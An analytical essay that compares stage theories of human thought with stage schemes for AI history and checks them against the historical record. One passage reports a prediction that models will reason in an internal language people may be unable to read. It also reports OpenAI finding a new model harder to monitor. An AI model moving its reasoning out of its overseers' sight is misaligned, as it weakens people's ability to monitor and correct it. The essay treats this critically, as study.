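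*LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (2026) is a long conversation between Benzon and Claude. Benzon describes a language model as an associative memory, which finds things by content rather than location. Such a memory is poor at long calculations, and he compares chain of thought to the paper that people use for arithmetic. He also proposes a first example of Rank 5, which he and Hays had never managed to describe. The example is an argument that the mathematician Miriam Yevick published in 1975. Yevick distinguished simple objects, which are best handled in sequential steps, from complex ones, which are best recognised as wholes. Benzon infers that any adequate mind needs both methods, and that the debate over whether AI should be neural, symbolic or a hybrid is therefore pointless.

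Claude wrote most of the supporting argument and nearly always agreed with Benzon, so its agreement adds little independent support. In *Botanical classification and the theory of evolution*, Benzon says that each method is more efficient and accurate than the other for its own kind of object, and that both are necessary. The second point doesn't follow from the first, because a less efficient method may still work. Even if both methods were necessary, they may not require two kinds of system, since the same neural network produces the sequential steps when a model writes out a chain of thought.

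If we accept Benzon's ranks, AI is not obviously the next one. In 2017 he assigned all existing computer technology to Rank 4, including IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at a television quiz. His candidate for Rank 5 is a theory about kinds of computation, which no machine has to embody. So a language model could be a very powerful product of Rank 4 without starting a new stage of human thought.

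### Donald, Auroux and Engelbart

According to Scientific American's *Rise of the Modern Mind*, the psychologist Merlin Donald's theory starts much earlier, more than four million years ago, with minds like those of chimpanzees. Such minds are good at grasping what is going on around them but retain few events in long-term memory. Donald's *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991) adds three stages to this starting point.

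In mimetic culture, which Donald associates with *Homo erectus*, people could deliberately re-enact events and rehearse actions. Someone could practise striking a stone and show others how to do it without words. Mythic culture came with speech, which let people join events into shared stories about how the world works. Theoretic culture relies on symbols outside the body, such as pictures, records and writing. These hold more than anyone can remember, and people can compare and correct them. Donald thinks the first two transitions required biological changes, while the third needed only new technology. Writing, grammar, calculus and formal logic all belong to this last stage.

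In *La révolution technologique de la grammatisation* (1994), the French philosopher and historian of linguistics Sylvain Auroux treats writing as the first technical revolution in language and the production of grammars and dictionaries as the second. He compares a grammar to a hammer because it extends a speaker's abilities as a hammer extends the hand's, giving the speaker rules and forms that no single speaker may have in their head. Scholars had written grammars in antiquity, but Auroux dates the great expansion to the Renaissance and after, when Europeans used Latin grammar as a model for describing languages all over the world. Antonio de Nebrija's 1492 grammar of Castilian is a famous early example. The historian Jacqueline Léon has since discussed computer processing of language as a possible third revolution.

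Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, described four stages of human thought in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In the first, people handled concepts in their minds. In the second, they used mental symbols to stand for those concepts. In Engelbart's example, a shepherd with twenty-seven sheep can remember that number and count the flock instead of remembering what every sheep looks like. In the third stage, people manipulated symbols outside the head, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. In the fourth, a machine stores, moves and transforms the symbols in front of them, following complicated rules and with very little effort from them.

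Engelbart thought the ease of handling symbols affects which ideas a culture develops. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He suggested that if all pencils had been that heavy, people would have written much less and might have developed different concepts. His fourth stage is close to the succession claim, but a person still directs the work, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that chooses its own next step.

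| | Mark of a new stage | Where the boundaries fall | Place of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzon and Hays | A new way to form abstract concepts | Speech, writing, calculation, computation | Medium of the fourth rank |
| Donald | A new way to represent and remember knowledge | Mimesis, speech, external symbols | Within the last stage |
| Auroux | A new technology for handling language | Writing, then grammars and dictionaries | Possibly a third revolution |
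| Engelbart | A new means of manipulating symbols | Mental concepts, mental symbols, symbols handled manually, symbols handled by machine | The fourth stage |

The theories disagree most about what happened between the first writing and the first computers. Benzon and Hays place a major boundary at written calculation. Auroux places one at grammar, which Benzon and Hays would presumably leave in Rank 2 as one more use of language to describe language. Engelbart and Donald place no boundary in those five thousand years, because a clay tablet and a page of calculus are both external symbols that people handle by hand. Formal logic is hard to fit into a single one of Benzon and Hays's ranks, because Aristotle's logic belongs to Rank 2 by date, while they count the symbolic logic of the late nineteenth century among the origins of Rank 4.

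None of the four theories treats writing, grammar, calculus and formal logic as successive stages, so anyone who claims that AI is repeating that sequence has to argue for the sequence separately.

### Boundaries chosen after the fact

The disagreements invite the objection that each theorist knows how history turned out and draws the lines to suit a favourite theme.

Benzon replies that he and Hays didn't invent their periods. They took the idea of four ages from Walter Wiora's 1965 history of music, and other historians also see major breaks at writing, the Renaissance and the early twentieth century. In his guide to the theory, Benzon adds that the futurist Alvin Toffler's three "waves" (agricultural, industrial and electronic) match Ranks 2 to 4. Benzon also says there that much of the work is descriptive and doesn't try to explain what caused the transitions. His reply is a fair answer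 to the charge that the periods are eccentric, but it answers the charge of hindsight less well, because he and Hays had the periods first and then found a mechanism for each.

The later boundaries have also moved. Benzon writes in one place that Rank 4 began "perhaps" with Darwin, but in a table in the same essay, which he warns is crude, he dates it to about fifty years ago. In 2017 he wrote that Rank 5 was still to come, and by 2026 he had a candidate for it from 1975.

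The mechanisms pose a harder problem, because people can define words in words before they can read. Hays took the term "metalingual" from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who pointed out in 1960 that children constantly use language to ask about language while learning to talk. Benzon and Hays can answer that the medium only makes a mechanism routine, and that a child who asks what "charity" means is far less systematic than Aristotle. That is reasonable, but it turns a claim about what people can do into a claim of degree, about how often and how systematically they do it.

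### One ladder, mostly European

Benzon and Hays locate the first rationalisation in ancient Greece, the first theorising in Renaissance Italy and the first model building in twentieth-century Europe. All three are European, so the stages may describe the history of one region rather than of human thought in general. Their evidence for Rank 1 raises a similar worry. Benzon acknowledges that the record of ancient preliterate societies is thin, so he infers what they were like from modern ones. But modern preliterate communities have histories as long as anyone else's, and they differ a great deal from one another. In *The Dual Role of Culture for Reconstructing Early Sapiens Cognition*, Bender, Mendoza Straffon and colleagues similarly argue that most attempts to reconstruct early human thinking neglect distinct cultural traditions and the diversity they produce.

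Benzon also cites Lawrence Kohlberg's finding that people in preliterate societies have less sophisticated moral concepts. Critics of Kohlberg have long argued that his scale favours the answers of educated Westerners, so this finding is weak evidence for ranking stages of thought.

In reply, Benzon can point to the Indian origin of the arithmetic behind Rank 3, and he says that several cultures reached Rank 2 independently. He also denies that the present is the summit of human development or that further progress is inevitable. These replies make the theory less triumphal, but they don't solve a problem with its evidence. Writing arose independently several times, which allows some comparison, but on his account Rank 3 arose only once and Rank 4 grew out of it. We therefore can't tell whether calculation had to come before model building or just happened to. The order in AI isn't an independent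 second case, because its developers already knew this history.

### Old methods beside new ones

The stages in these theories don't replace one another, so it isn't strong evidence against them that people who use computers still speak in metaphors and look words up in dictionaries. Donald describes the modern mind as a hybrid that keeps its mimetic and mythic layers. Benzon and Hays say that ranks accumulate, and that people in some regions of the world and parts of every population continue to think by earlier methods. *Cultural Ranks Revisited* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote from a discussion with Benzon, goes further and calls the ranks "stability regimes, not stages" that can take centuries to spread. The ranks still fit the definition of stages in a stage model, even if the change between them is gradual, because they differ in kind and build on one another in order.

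Persistence makes it harder to say when a stage has begun. Benzon assigns a culture the highest rank available to "a substantial fraction of its population", but he gives no figure and allows that fraction to be a managing elite. On a generous reading, a few dozen scholars might be enough to put a country in Rank 3, while a stricter reading would delay the date until schools widely taught written arithmetic. The same choice affects any timeline of AI, because the first system to prove a theorem may appear decades before systems that do so routinely.

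## Models that divide the history of AI into stages

In *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025), engineers and computer scientists at two American universities, claim that AI is repeating the history of human cognitive technology in five stages. They match each stage with an older invention: cuneiform (the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia), the alphabet, grammar and logic, calculus, and modern formal logic. They say the parallel is more than a metaphor. They think AI development runs into the same problems that people faced, and that the solutions form a "necessary, if not inevitable" path.

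### From cuneiform to formal logic

In this scheme, expert systems correspond to early cuneiform, which Mesopotamian officials used to keep track of grain, beer and livestock. Scribes took years to learn its many signs. Fang and colleagues liken those signs to an expert system's store of facts and if-then rules, and the scribes' conventions for combining signs to the part of the program that applies the rules. The expert system MYCIN could diagnose blood infections and do nothing else. Such programs couldn't learn or handle cases their rules didn't cover, and programmers took a long time to extract the rules from experts. Fang and colleagues blame these limits on the symbols, which were too closely tied to particular things to cope with ambiguity, and conclude that AI first had to find an equivalent of the alphabet.

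Fang and colleagues think AI reached a stage like the alphabet in 2017, with the transformer. A letter stands for a sound and doesn't look like anything it helps to name, so a few letters can spell any word. A transformer likewise breaks any input into tokens. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents how the token relates to others, and combines the embeddings using a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. It scores one token's query against every token's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. This works on sentences, pixels or protein sequences. However, people can no longer see how the system works, because a doctor, for example, can read an if-then rule but not an embedding. Fang and colleagues therefore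 argue that people need tools to inspect and govern these models.

Those tools make up the grammar and logic stage, where Fang and colleagues place the present. Greek scholars could study the structure of an argument once someone had written it down, and chain of thought similarly turns a model's reasoning into text that people can examine. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, then learns from an AI's judgements of further answers. Fang and colleagues also include ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. But a small mistake early in a long chain of reasoning in ordinary language can spoil everything after it without anyone noticing.

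This is why they expect a "calculus of thought". Many problems about change required a painstaking geometrical argument before the notation of Newton and Leibniz reduced them to almost mechanical rules. They expect neuro-symbolic systems and program synthesis to do the same for AI. In program synthesis, a model writes a program that solves the problem instead of explaining the solution in words. Their main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests a point or line to add to a diagram and a separate program works out what follows, until it finds a proof. Because the program follows the rules of geometry, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

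In the final stage, AI is built on explicit axioms and rules of inference so that people can prove it is safe and aligned with human values. Fang and colleagues compare this stage with the search for a perfect logical language from Leibniz to Frege and Russell. They acknowledge Gödel's later proof that any single formal system has limits, but they still think the stage must come, because people will demand formal guarantees once critical infrastructure depends on AI.

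### Whether each stage needs the one before

In a stage model, each stage has to depend on the one before, so a series of failures and replacements is not enough. The failure of expert systems shows that AI needed a different approach, but it doesn't show that expert systems had to come first. No part of a transformer comes from the rules of the expert system MYCIN. Transformers grew out of research on neural networks, which competed with the rule-based approach for decades. If nobody had ever built an expert system, researchers might well have still arrived at the transformer, perhaps sooner.

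Expert systems may not belong at the start, either. Fang and colleagues compare them with cuneiform because they were narrow and laborious to build. But expert systems do formal logic, deriving conclusions from explicit rules, and people can inspect every step. Their method of reasoning therefore resembles the last stage more than the first.

The comparison between tokens and letters has a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues attribute the alphabet's power to its small number of letters, which have no meaning of their own, and contrast it with the thousands of signs in cuneiform. A large language model typically has tens of thousands of tokens, many of them whole words, and its embeddings represent something about each token's meaning. Tokens are therefore more like word signs than letters. Tokens, embeddings and attention also all existed before the transformer was introduced in 2017. The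 transformer was new because it relied on attention alone, without reading the text one word at a time as earlier networks had.

For each later transition, Fang and colleagues identify a real difficulty but wrongly present one solution as the necessary next step. For example, people who can't understand a network can study the numbers inside it or ask it to write out its reasoning, and either method can come first.

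### What the model predicts

The scheme is more useful when it is used to make testable predictions, and Fang and colleagues make at least four.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic systems and program synthesis will replace reasoning in ordinary language | Models solve long problems reliably in ordinary language |
| Models will develop their own formal languages for internal reasoning | Leading models keep reasoning in human languages, or in numbers that follow no grammar |
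| Logical and mathematical operations will move into the network itself | Networks keep their present design and use separate programs for logic |
| People will prove that AI systems are safe and aligned | Developers go on relying on tests and monitoring |

None of these has a date, so a supporter can always say that the stage has not arrived yet.

The first prediction depends on how errors build up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a chain of 100 steps contains no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A program that rejects every faulty step would solve this, provided the model could try again. But if the model detects and corrects nine out of ten of its own mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of a correct chain rises to about 90%. The need for a formal checker therefore depends on how reliably models correct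 their own mistakes, which experiments can measure. A checker also can't verify that the model translated the original problem into formal language correctly.

Fang and colleagues value the chain-of-thought stage because people can read the reasoning, but they expect models to replace it in the next stage with a shorter, more precise internal language that people may be unable to read directly. They think a model could provably translate this language back when an auditor needed it. In the meantime, developers have a reason to keep the readable version. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI found its new model harder to monitor, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested getting models to write more in their chain of thought.

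As an example of logic inside the network, Fang and colleagues imagine attention that can act as a logical "and" instead of a weighted average. They also suggest replacing tokens with units that combine like the parts of a Chinese character, where one part gives a clue to the meaning and another to the sound. A model could then guess at a new concept from its parts, as a reader can with "hydro-electric". But this would move AI from an alphabet back towards the kind of script that, in their account, shared the limits of expert systems. They could answer that Chinese characters, unlike simple pictures, have reusable parts. In that case, the important feature is reusable parts, and an alphabet is only one way to get them.

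Whether a system can be proved safe depends largely on which property one wants to prove. Fang and colleagues describe a short program that handles new employees, and a proof that it never sends a contract before creating the person's account. That condition is precise. Researchers can also prove some facts about neural networks, such as that the output stays within certain limits for a stated range of inputs. "Acts in line with human values" is not yet a precise condition. Someone would first have to define it formally, and a proof would be only as good as that definition.

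### A chart of model size

Fang and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Apart from historical parallels and examples of AI systems, their main evidence is a chart of the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in notable AI models. They interpret the sharp rise in these counts around 2017 and 2018 as the arrival of AI's alphabet.

The bend in the chart is real, at least for language models. Epoch AI's *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* estimates that model size grew by a factor of ten million from the 1950s to about 2018. Language models then grew by another factor of ten thousand much more quickly. But such charts include some models partly because they are big. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the current version of the source that Fang and colleagues used, a model can qualify as notable just by costing over a million dollars to train.

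The larger problem is that parameters measure size, not ability. Scientific American reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size, reached the same score.

The largest jump on the chart also partly reversed. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 1.8 trillion. From the price and speed of later models, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. These estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. But developers had published the sizes of some other models. One of these, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters and did better overall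 on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil suggests several reasons why models became smaller. Smaller models cost less to run for millions of users, and developers had learned to train them on more text and to have them imitate larger ones. Chain of thought was another reason, because a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees needs to write quickly and cheaply. The technique that Fang and colleagues treat as the start of a new stage therefore helped make models smaller, so AI's progress from the alphabet to grammar would look like a decline on their chart.

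Erdil expected models to grow again. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Omdia that the leading models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years. AI has kept improving despite this slowdown in size, and Epoch AI's index of ability has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

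A chart of size also cannot show what caused the growth. Fang and colleagues use it to support their view that AI needed a new kind of representation, not just more data and faster computers. But they also explain that attention handles all tokens at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. That explains how developers could suddenly train much larger networks, whether or not tokens resemble an alphabet.

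### A formula for a revolution

In a companion paper, *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025), the same three engineers argue for the succession claim. They say AI amplifies thought, as writing did, whereas steam engines amplified muscle. To make this exact, they borrow a standard formula from economics:

P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

P is cognitive productivity, the amount of mental work people get done. C is their mental capacity, K is the knowledge they can access, and E is their effort. A is a constant that covers everything else, such as institutions. The exponents add up to 1 and determine how strongly each factor affects P. Writing and printing both increase K. AI multiplies C by η_C and E by η_E.

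Fang and colleagues define a revolution by what people gain from a little extra capacity or effort. If AI makes this gain at least τ times as large as before, they call it a revolution. When one divides the gain with AI by the gain without it, everything the two have in common cancels, which leaves a simple test:

η_C^α × η_E^γ ≥ τ

Suppose α is 0.4 and γ is 0.3, and AI doubles people's capacity and makes their effort 1.5 times as effective. Then 2^0.4 is about 1.32 and 1.5^0.3 is about 1.13, so the left side is about 1.49. AI is then a revolution if τ is 1.4 but not if τ is 1.5. If τ is 2, AI would have to multiply capacity by about 4.2 instead of 2. Fang and colleagues never give τ a value, so the test can't determine whether AI is a revolution.

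They don't estimate the multipliers either, though they cite results that might have helped. In one test, an AI system reviewed contracts in 26 seconds with 94% accuracy, while experienced lawyers averaged 92 minutes and 85%. The AI was more than 200 times as fast on that task, but this is weak evidence of how much a lawyer with an AI system gets done in a week.

Choosing a value for τ would not fix the comparison with writing. Writing and printing increase K both before and after AI arrives, so they cancel too, and the result is the same whether writing had a huge effect or none. In a similar test of writing alone, with β at 0.3, writing would match AI's 1.49 if it had multiplied the knowledge people could get at by about 3.8, but nobody has a good way to measure that. The formula also doesn't distinguish language from steam power, because the same inequality describes a steam engine if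 C stands for muscular strength instead of mental capacity.

Even a successful test would support only the succession claim, and not the five stages.

### DARPA's three waves

Other people have divided the history of AI without comparing it to writing. One well-known scheme comes from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. John Launchbury, then head of its information innovation office, described three waves in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). First-wave systems follow rules that experts write from their own knowledge. Tax software, for example, reasons well about a tax form but can't learn or perceive. Second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can recognise faces and voices but reason poorly.

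Launchbury expected third-wave systems to build models that explain what they perceive. When a second-wave system labels a picture as a cat, it can at best explain the label by reporting that "cat" came out as most probable. A third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur. It would also learn to read a handwritten digit from one or two examples, using a model of how a hand moves, whereas second-wave systems needed 50,000 or more.

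DARPA (2018) dated the first wave, based on hand-written rules, from the 1960s and the second, based on learning from data, from the 1990s. This places the main boundary so far at least two decades before the transformer. Launchbury illustrated the difference with two races for driverless cars over about 150 miles of desert. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, partly because their vision systems couldn't tell a shadow from a rock. A year later five cars finished, and Launchbury gave most of the credit to machine learning.

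Fang and colleagues extend the cuneiform stage to 2017 and say that AI needed its alphabet, the transformer, to escape the limits of expert systems. The cars that crossed the desert had already overcome an important limit without a transformer. Fang and colleagues could reply that such a car is still a narrow system, and that general ability came only with language models. Their first stage would still include two very different kinds of AI, one that people programmed with rules and one that learned.

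DARPA's waves also overlap. Launchbury said first-wave methods were still important and had just done well in a contest to find security flaws in software. Prabhakar, the agency's director at the time, also described the first wave as "still advancing" in the slides for a talk, *Powerful But Limited*. Launchbury thought the third wave would bring the other two together, which is close to what Fang and colleagues expect from neuro-symbolic systems, although the two schemes disagree about the past.

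It is hard to say whether the third wave has begun. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) still placed AI in the second wave because current models learn from statistical associations. But language models that handle images have some of the abilities Launchbury expected of the third. They can mention a cat's ears and paws when explaining why a picture shows a cat, and they can often learn a new task from one or two examples. Their explanations may not match the computation that produced the answer, so this isn't quite what Launchbury wanted.

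### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's scheme divides AI development into five levels by ability alone. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation. In July 2024 the company's leaders told staff that OpenAI was at the chatbot level and "on the cusp" of reasoners. Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024) reports that a reasoner should handle basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools.

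These definitions don't require the levels to come in this order. A bakery, for example, is an organisation that can run without anyone who has a doctorate or invents anything. *Closer to Language than Steam* also includes an example that came out of order. In 2020, researchers at MIT used a neural network to screen over 100 million chemical compounds and found a new antibiotic, halicin. That network aided in an invention two years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI presumably meant more general systems, but its short definitions don't specify how general a system has to be.

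Goldman contrasts the levels with a Google DeepMind scale that runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The steps on that scale differ in degree of skill, not in kind.

Goldman also pointed out that OpenAI's levels don't show where artificial general intelligence (AGI) begins. The company defines AGI as a system that works autonomously and does better than people at most economically valuable work. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model qualified. By November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman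 and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up. The 2024 levels offer little guidance on those steps, which lie beyond human ability.

### From human data to experience

David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, divide the history of AI into three eras by the source of its training data. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaGo learned by trial and error in closed worlds with clear rewards. The era of human data began with GPT-3, according to TechRepublic's summary of the scheme, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect a third era in which AI agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

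"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that developers are running out of good human data, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Its example of the shift from human data to experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof assistant. Outside mathematics, the rewards that systems learn from would come from measurements. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today it might learn from an expert's judgment of whether its advice sounds good.

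Silver and Sutton describe a third era of AI that would return to learning from experience. They argue that researchers largely gave up this method when language models proved so versatile, and so lost the ability of systems like AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero to discover their own strategies. The third era would combine that ability with the versatility of language models.

Silver and Sutton, like Fang and colleagues, think human language is unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's reasoning. But Silver and Sutton allow for continuous or distributed replacements as well as symbolic ones, so a model that reasoned in long lists of numbers would fit their view but count against that of Fang and colleagues.

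Silver and Sutton also disagree with Fang and colleagues about what holds current models back. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago, which might attribute a physical event to spirits in things. One trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. A formal checker would not have been enough, because an argument from false premises can be valid. If inherited false beliefs are the main obstacle, a calculus of thought won't remove them, however reliable each step becomes. Fang and colleagues have a stronger case in mathematics, where a proof is enough to establish a result.

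### The same systems in four schemes

Classifying the same systems under each scheme shows most clearly how the schemes differ. None of the proposers classifies all five systems below, so several entries apply a scheme's definitions to a system its proposer did not classify.

| | Fang and colleagues | DARPA | OpenAI | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, 1970s | Cuneiform | First wave | No level | No era |
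| AlphaGo, 2016 | Cuneiform, by date | Second wave | No level | Simulation |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Alphabet | Second wave | Roughly a chatbot | Human data |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Early calculus | First and second combined | Reasoner, in mathematics only | Early experience |
| A coding agent, 2026 | Grammar or calculus | Second wave, or third by ability | Agent | Human data and experience |

AlphaGo and GPT-3 belong in the same era if eras are defined by learning from data, but in different eras if they are defined by whether people produced most of the data. The coding agent is hard to place even within the five-stage model. It reasons in ordinary language, which puts it in the grammar stage, but it also solves problems by writing programs, which fits Fang and colleagues' definition of program synthesis.

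These schemes can all be accurate because they divide the same history by different criteria. But the five-stage model depends on the transformer being a turning point comparable to the alphabet, and none of the other three has a boundary there. Launchbury could not have included one, since he was writing a few months before the transformer appeared, but Forecast International still kept language models in the second wave eight years later. Silver and Sutton place a boundary at GPT-3, which is a transformer, but because of its training data rather than its design.

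All four schemes say that a new stage was beginning or about to begin when they were proposed. Launchbury saw the third wave arriving in 2017, and OpenAI considered itself close to reasoners in 2024. In 2025, Silver and Sutton placed AI "on the threshold" of a new era, and Fang and colleagues saw it moving into the calculus stage. The proposers also had a stake in the stage they predicted. DARPA announced two billion dollars of research on the third wave, Silver and Sutton had spent their careers on reinforcement learning, and Fang and colleagues offered three business ideas for startups, two of them for the calculus stage. This is a reason to trust the newest boundary in each scheme less than the older ones, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

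## Whether the historical record fits the proposed order

The five-stage model takes its order from human history: cuneiform, the alphabet, grammar and logic, calculus, and modern formal logic. For AI to repeat that order, people must have made the inventions in that order, and each must have helped to bring about the next. The dates fit fairly well if we consider only Mesopotamia, Greece and western Europe. It is much harder to show that each invention depended on the one before, and AI went through the corresponding stages in almost the reverse order.

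### Clay tokens and the first accounts

Fang and colleagues are right that Mesopotamian writing began with bookkeeping. Most of the earliest tablets, from the city of Uruk in what is now southern Iraq, are records of goods. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat proposed the best-known theory of how officials came to keep written accounts.

According to *Tokens and Writing* (Schmandt-Besserat, 2013), people from Syria to Iran began counting goods with small clay tokens in about 7500 BCE. Each kind of goods had its own shape, so three jars of oil took three egg-shaped tokens. In about 3300 BCE accountants started pressing the tokens for an unpaid debt into the wet surface of a hollow clay ball, to show what it contained, and then sealing them inside. Within a century they were making the marks on solid tablets and leaving out the tokens. By about 3100 BCE they had number signs, and wrote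 33 jars of oil as three circles for the tens, three wedges for the ones and a single sign for oil. A century later they needed to record people's names, so they used pictures to stand for sounds. In Sumerian "man" was *lu* and "mouth" was *ka*, so pictures of a man and a mouth could spell something like "Lucas".

Schmandt-Besserat thinks thousands of years of counting with tokens taught people to think more abstractly, and calls it "the necessary foundation for the invention of writing".

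The evidence linking tokens to cuneiform signs is weak, however. Zimansky (1993), an archaeologist reviewing the two volumes in which Schmandt-Besserat published her data, entered her catalogue of about 7,400 tokens into a database and counted each type. Schmandt-Besserat had matched some fifty of the more elaborate tokens to cuneiform signs, most persuasively a disc with a cross on it, which resembles the sign for "sheep". Sheep are very common in later Mesopotamian accounts, but the catalogue has only 15 sheep tokens and one cow, compared with 60 "nails", some from the eighth millennium BCE. Of her 508 subtypes, 58% appeared once or not at all. Excavators often ignored small lumps of clay, so many tokens must be missing, but that doesn't explain why nails outnumber sheep by four to one.

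The simpler part of the theory has held up better. Scholars widely accept that people used plain cones and spheres as counters and that the marks these left became number signs. The word signs probably had several sources. Some resemble designs, such as a fringed cloth and a jar in a net, on the seals that officials had long pressed into clay. The Assyriologist Piotr Michalowski, quoted on a website about the ancient city of Urkesh, considers early cuneiform "materially and structurally a completely new semiotic form". On his view, its inventors borrowed from older systems but didn't simply extend one of them.

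Mesopotamian officials also wrote tablets containing only numbers before they had word signs, and centuries passed before scribes regularly wrote whole sentences. A notation for quantities therefore came before a notation for language there. Fang and colleagues could reply that their mathematical stage begins with calculus, not counting. Other writing systems may not have started with accounts. The oldest substantial body of Chinese writing, from about 1200 BCE, consists mainly of questions that diviners put to gods and ancestors.

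### Abstract thought without an alphabet

Fang and colleagues say cuneiform was "not a generative system for open-ended reasoning" and that scribes could record a law in it but not easily debate the philosophy of justice. Yet around 1000 BCE a Babylonian scholar used it to write the *Babylonian Theodicy*, a long dialogue in which a man who has suffered all his life argues with a friend about why the gods let the wicked prosper.

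The account of the alphabet's effects relies on a hypothesis that the physicist Robert Logan developed with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. In *Alphabet Mother of Invention*, Logan argues that an alphabet breaks words into meaningless sounds and represents these with meaningless letters, so children who learn to read practise analysis, abstraction and classification, whatever they are reading. He and McLuhan wanted to explain why theoretical science began in the West and not in China, which was ahead in so much technology. They noted that the alphabet, codified law, monotheism, theoretical science, formal logic and individualism all arose between Mesopotamia and the Aegean between 2000 and 500 BCE. They denied that the alphabet directly caused the other developments, but thought it provided a framework for them.

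Fang and colleagues include codified law among the things the alphabet encouraged, but they also mention Hammurabi's laws, issued in about 1750 BCE, as an achievement of cuneiform. Logan and McLuhan avoid this contradiction by allowing "phonetic syllabaries" to have the same effect as the alphabet. But cuneiform had many signs for syllables, so this concession removes most of the contrast between the first two stages.

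The classicist Eric Havelock made a stronger claim. He thought the Greek alphabet made it possible to move from describing actions to defining abstractions, and that statements joining two abstractions with "is" were the start of philosophy and science. People without writing have to memorise whatever they want to preserve, and actions are easier to remember than definitions. In *The Alphabetic Mind* (1986), Havelock points out that Homer asks the Muse to sing of a wrath that ravages and puts burdens on the Greeks, where a modern critic would write "my subject is the wrath of Achilles". In Hesiod, a little later, justice is a runner in a race and then a girl whom men drag away, while Plato's characters ask what justice is.

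Homer is somewhat less concrete than this suggests. In the second book of the *Iliad*, Odysseus tells the troops that the rule of many is not good, which is a general judgement about an abstraction. The Greek leaves out "is", but Havelock says that speakers normally did so until Plato's day and accepts that something else can serve the same function. He is also comparing an epic poem with philosophical prose, which would probably differ in any period. *Poetry, Rhetoric, Philosophy* (1994), a dissertation that defends the idea of a revolution in Greek literacy, reports that most scholars by then saw a smooth transition instead.

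Even if Havelock is right about the Greeks, his explanation doesn't single out the alphabet. A clay tablet or a scroll of Chinese characters also saves people from memorising a text. He favours the alphabet in particular because reading it becomes automatic, whereas he thinks reading thousands of characters takes so much effort that readers have trouble with unfamiliar statements. He applies this to Japan as well in *Chinese Characters and the Greek Alphabet*, saying that a Japanese writer can record what the West has taught him but will find it difficult to produce new statements in his own script. Havelock admitted that he had no personal knowledge of Chinese. But in 1683 the Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu, writing in Chinese characters, described determinants, a tool for solving systems of equations, about ten years before Leibniz described them in Europe.

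Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against both versions. A Babylonian tablet from between about 1800 and 1600 BCE poses a problem that we would write as x² + x = ¾. The area of a square plus its side comes to ¾, and the student has to find the side. The scribe's solution goes like this:

1. Take 1, the number of sides added, and halve it to get ½.
2. Multiply ½ by itself to get ¼.
3. Add this to ¾ to get 1.
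4. The square root of 1 is 1. Subtract the ½ to get ½, which is the side.

The same steps solve any problem of this form. No farmer needs to add an area to a length, so this goes beyond record-keeping.

The historian Mathieu Ossendrijver showed in 2016 that, some time between 350 and 50 BCE, Babylonian astronomers calculated how far Jupiter moved across the sky as the area of a trapezium. Jupiter's speed fell steadily from 12 minutes of arc a day to 9½ over 60 days, so they multiplied the average, 10¾, by 60 and got 645 minutes, or 10¾ degrees. Students now learn in calculus to find distance as the area under a graph of speed.

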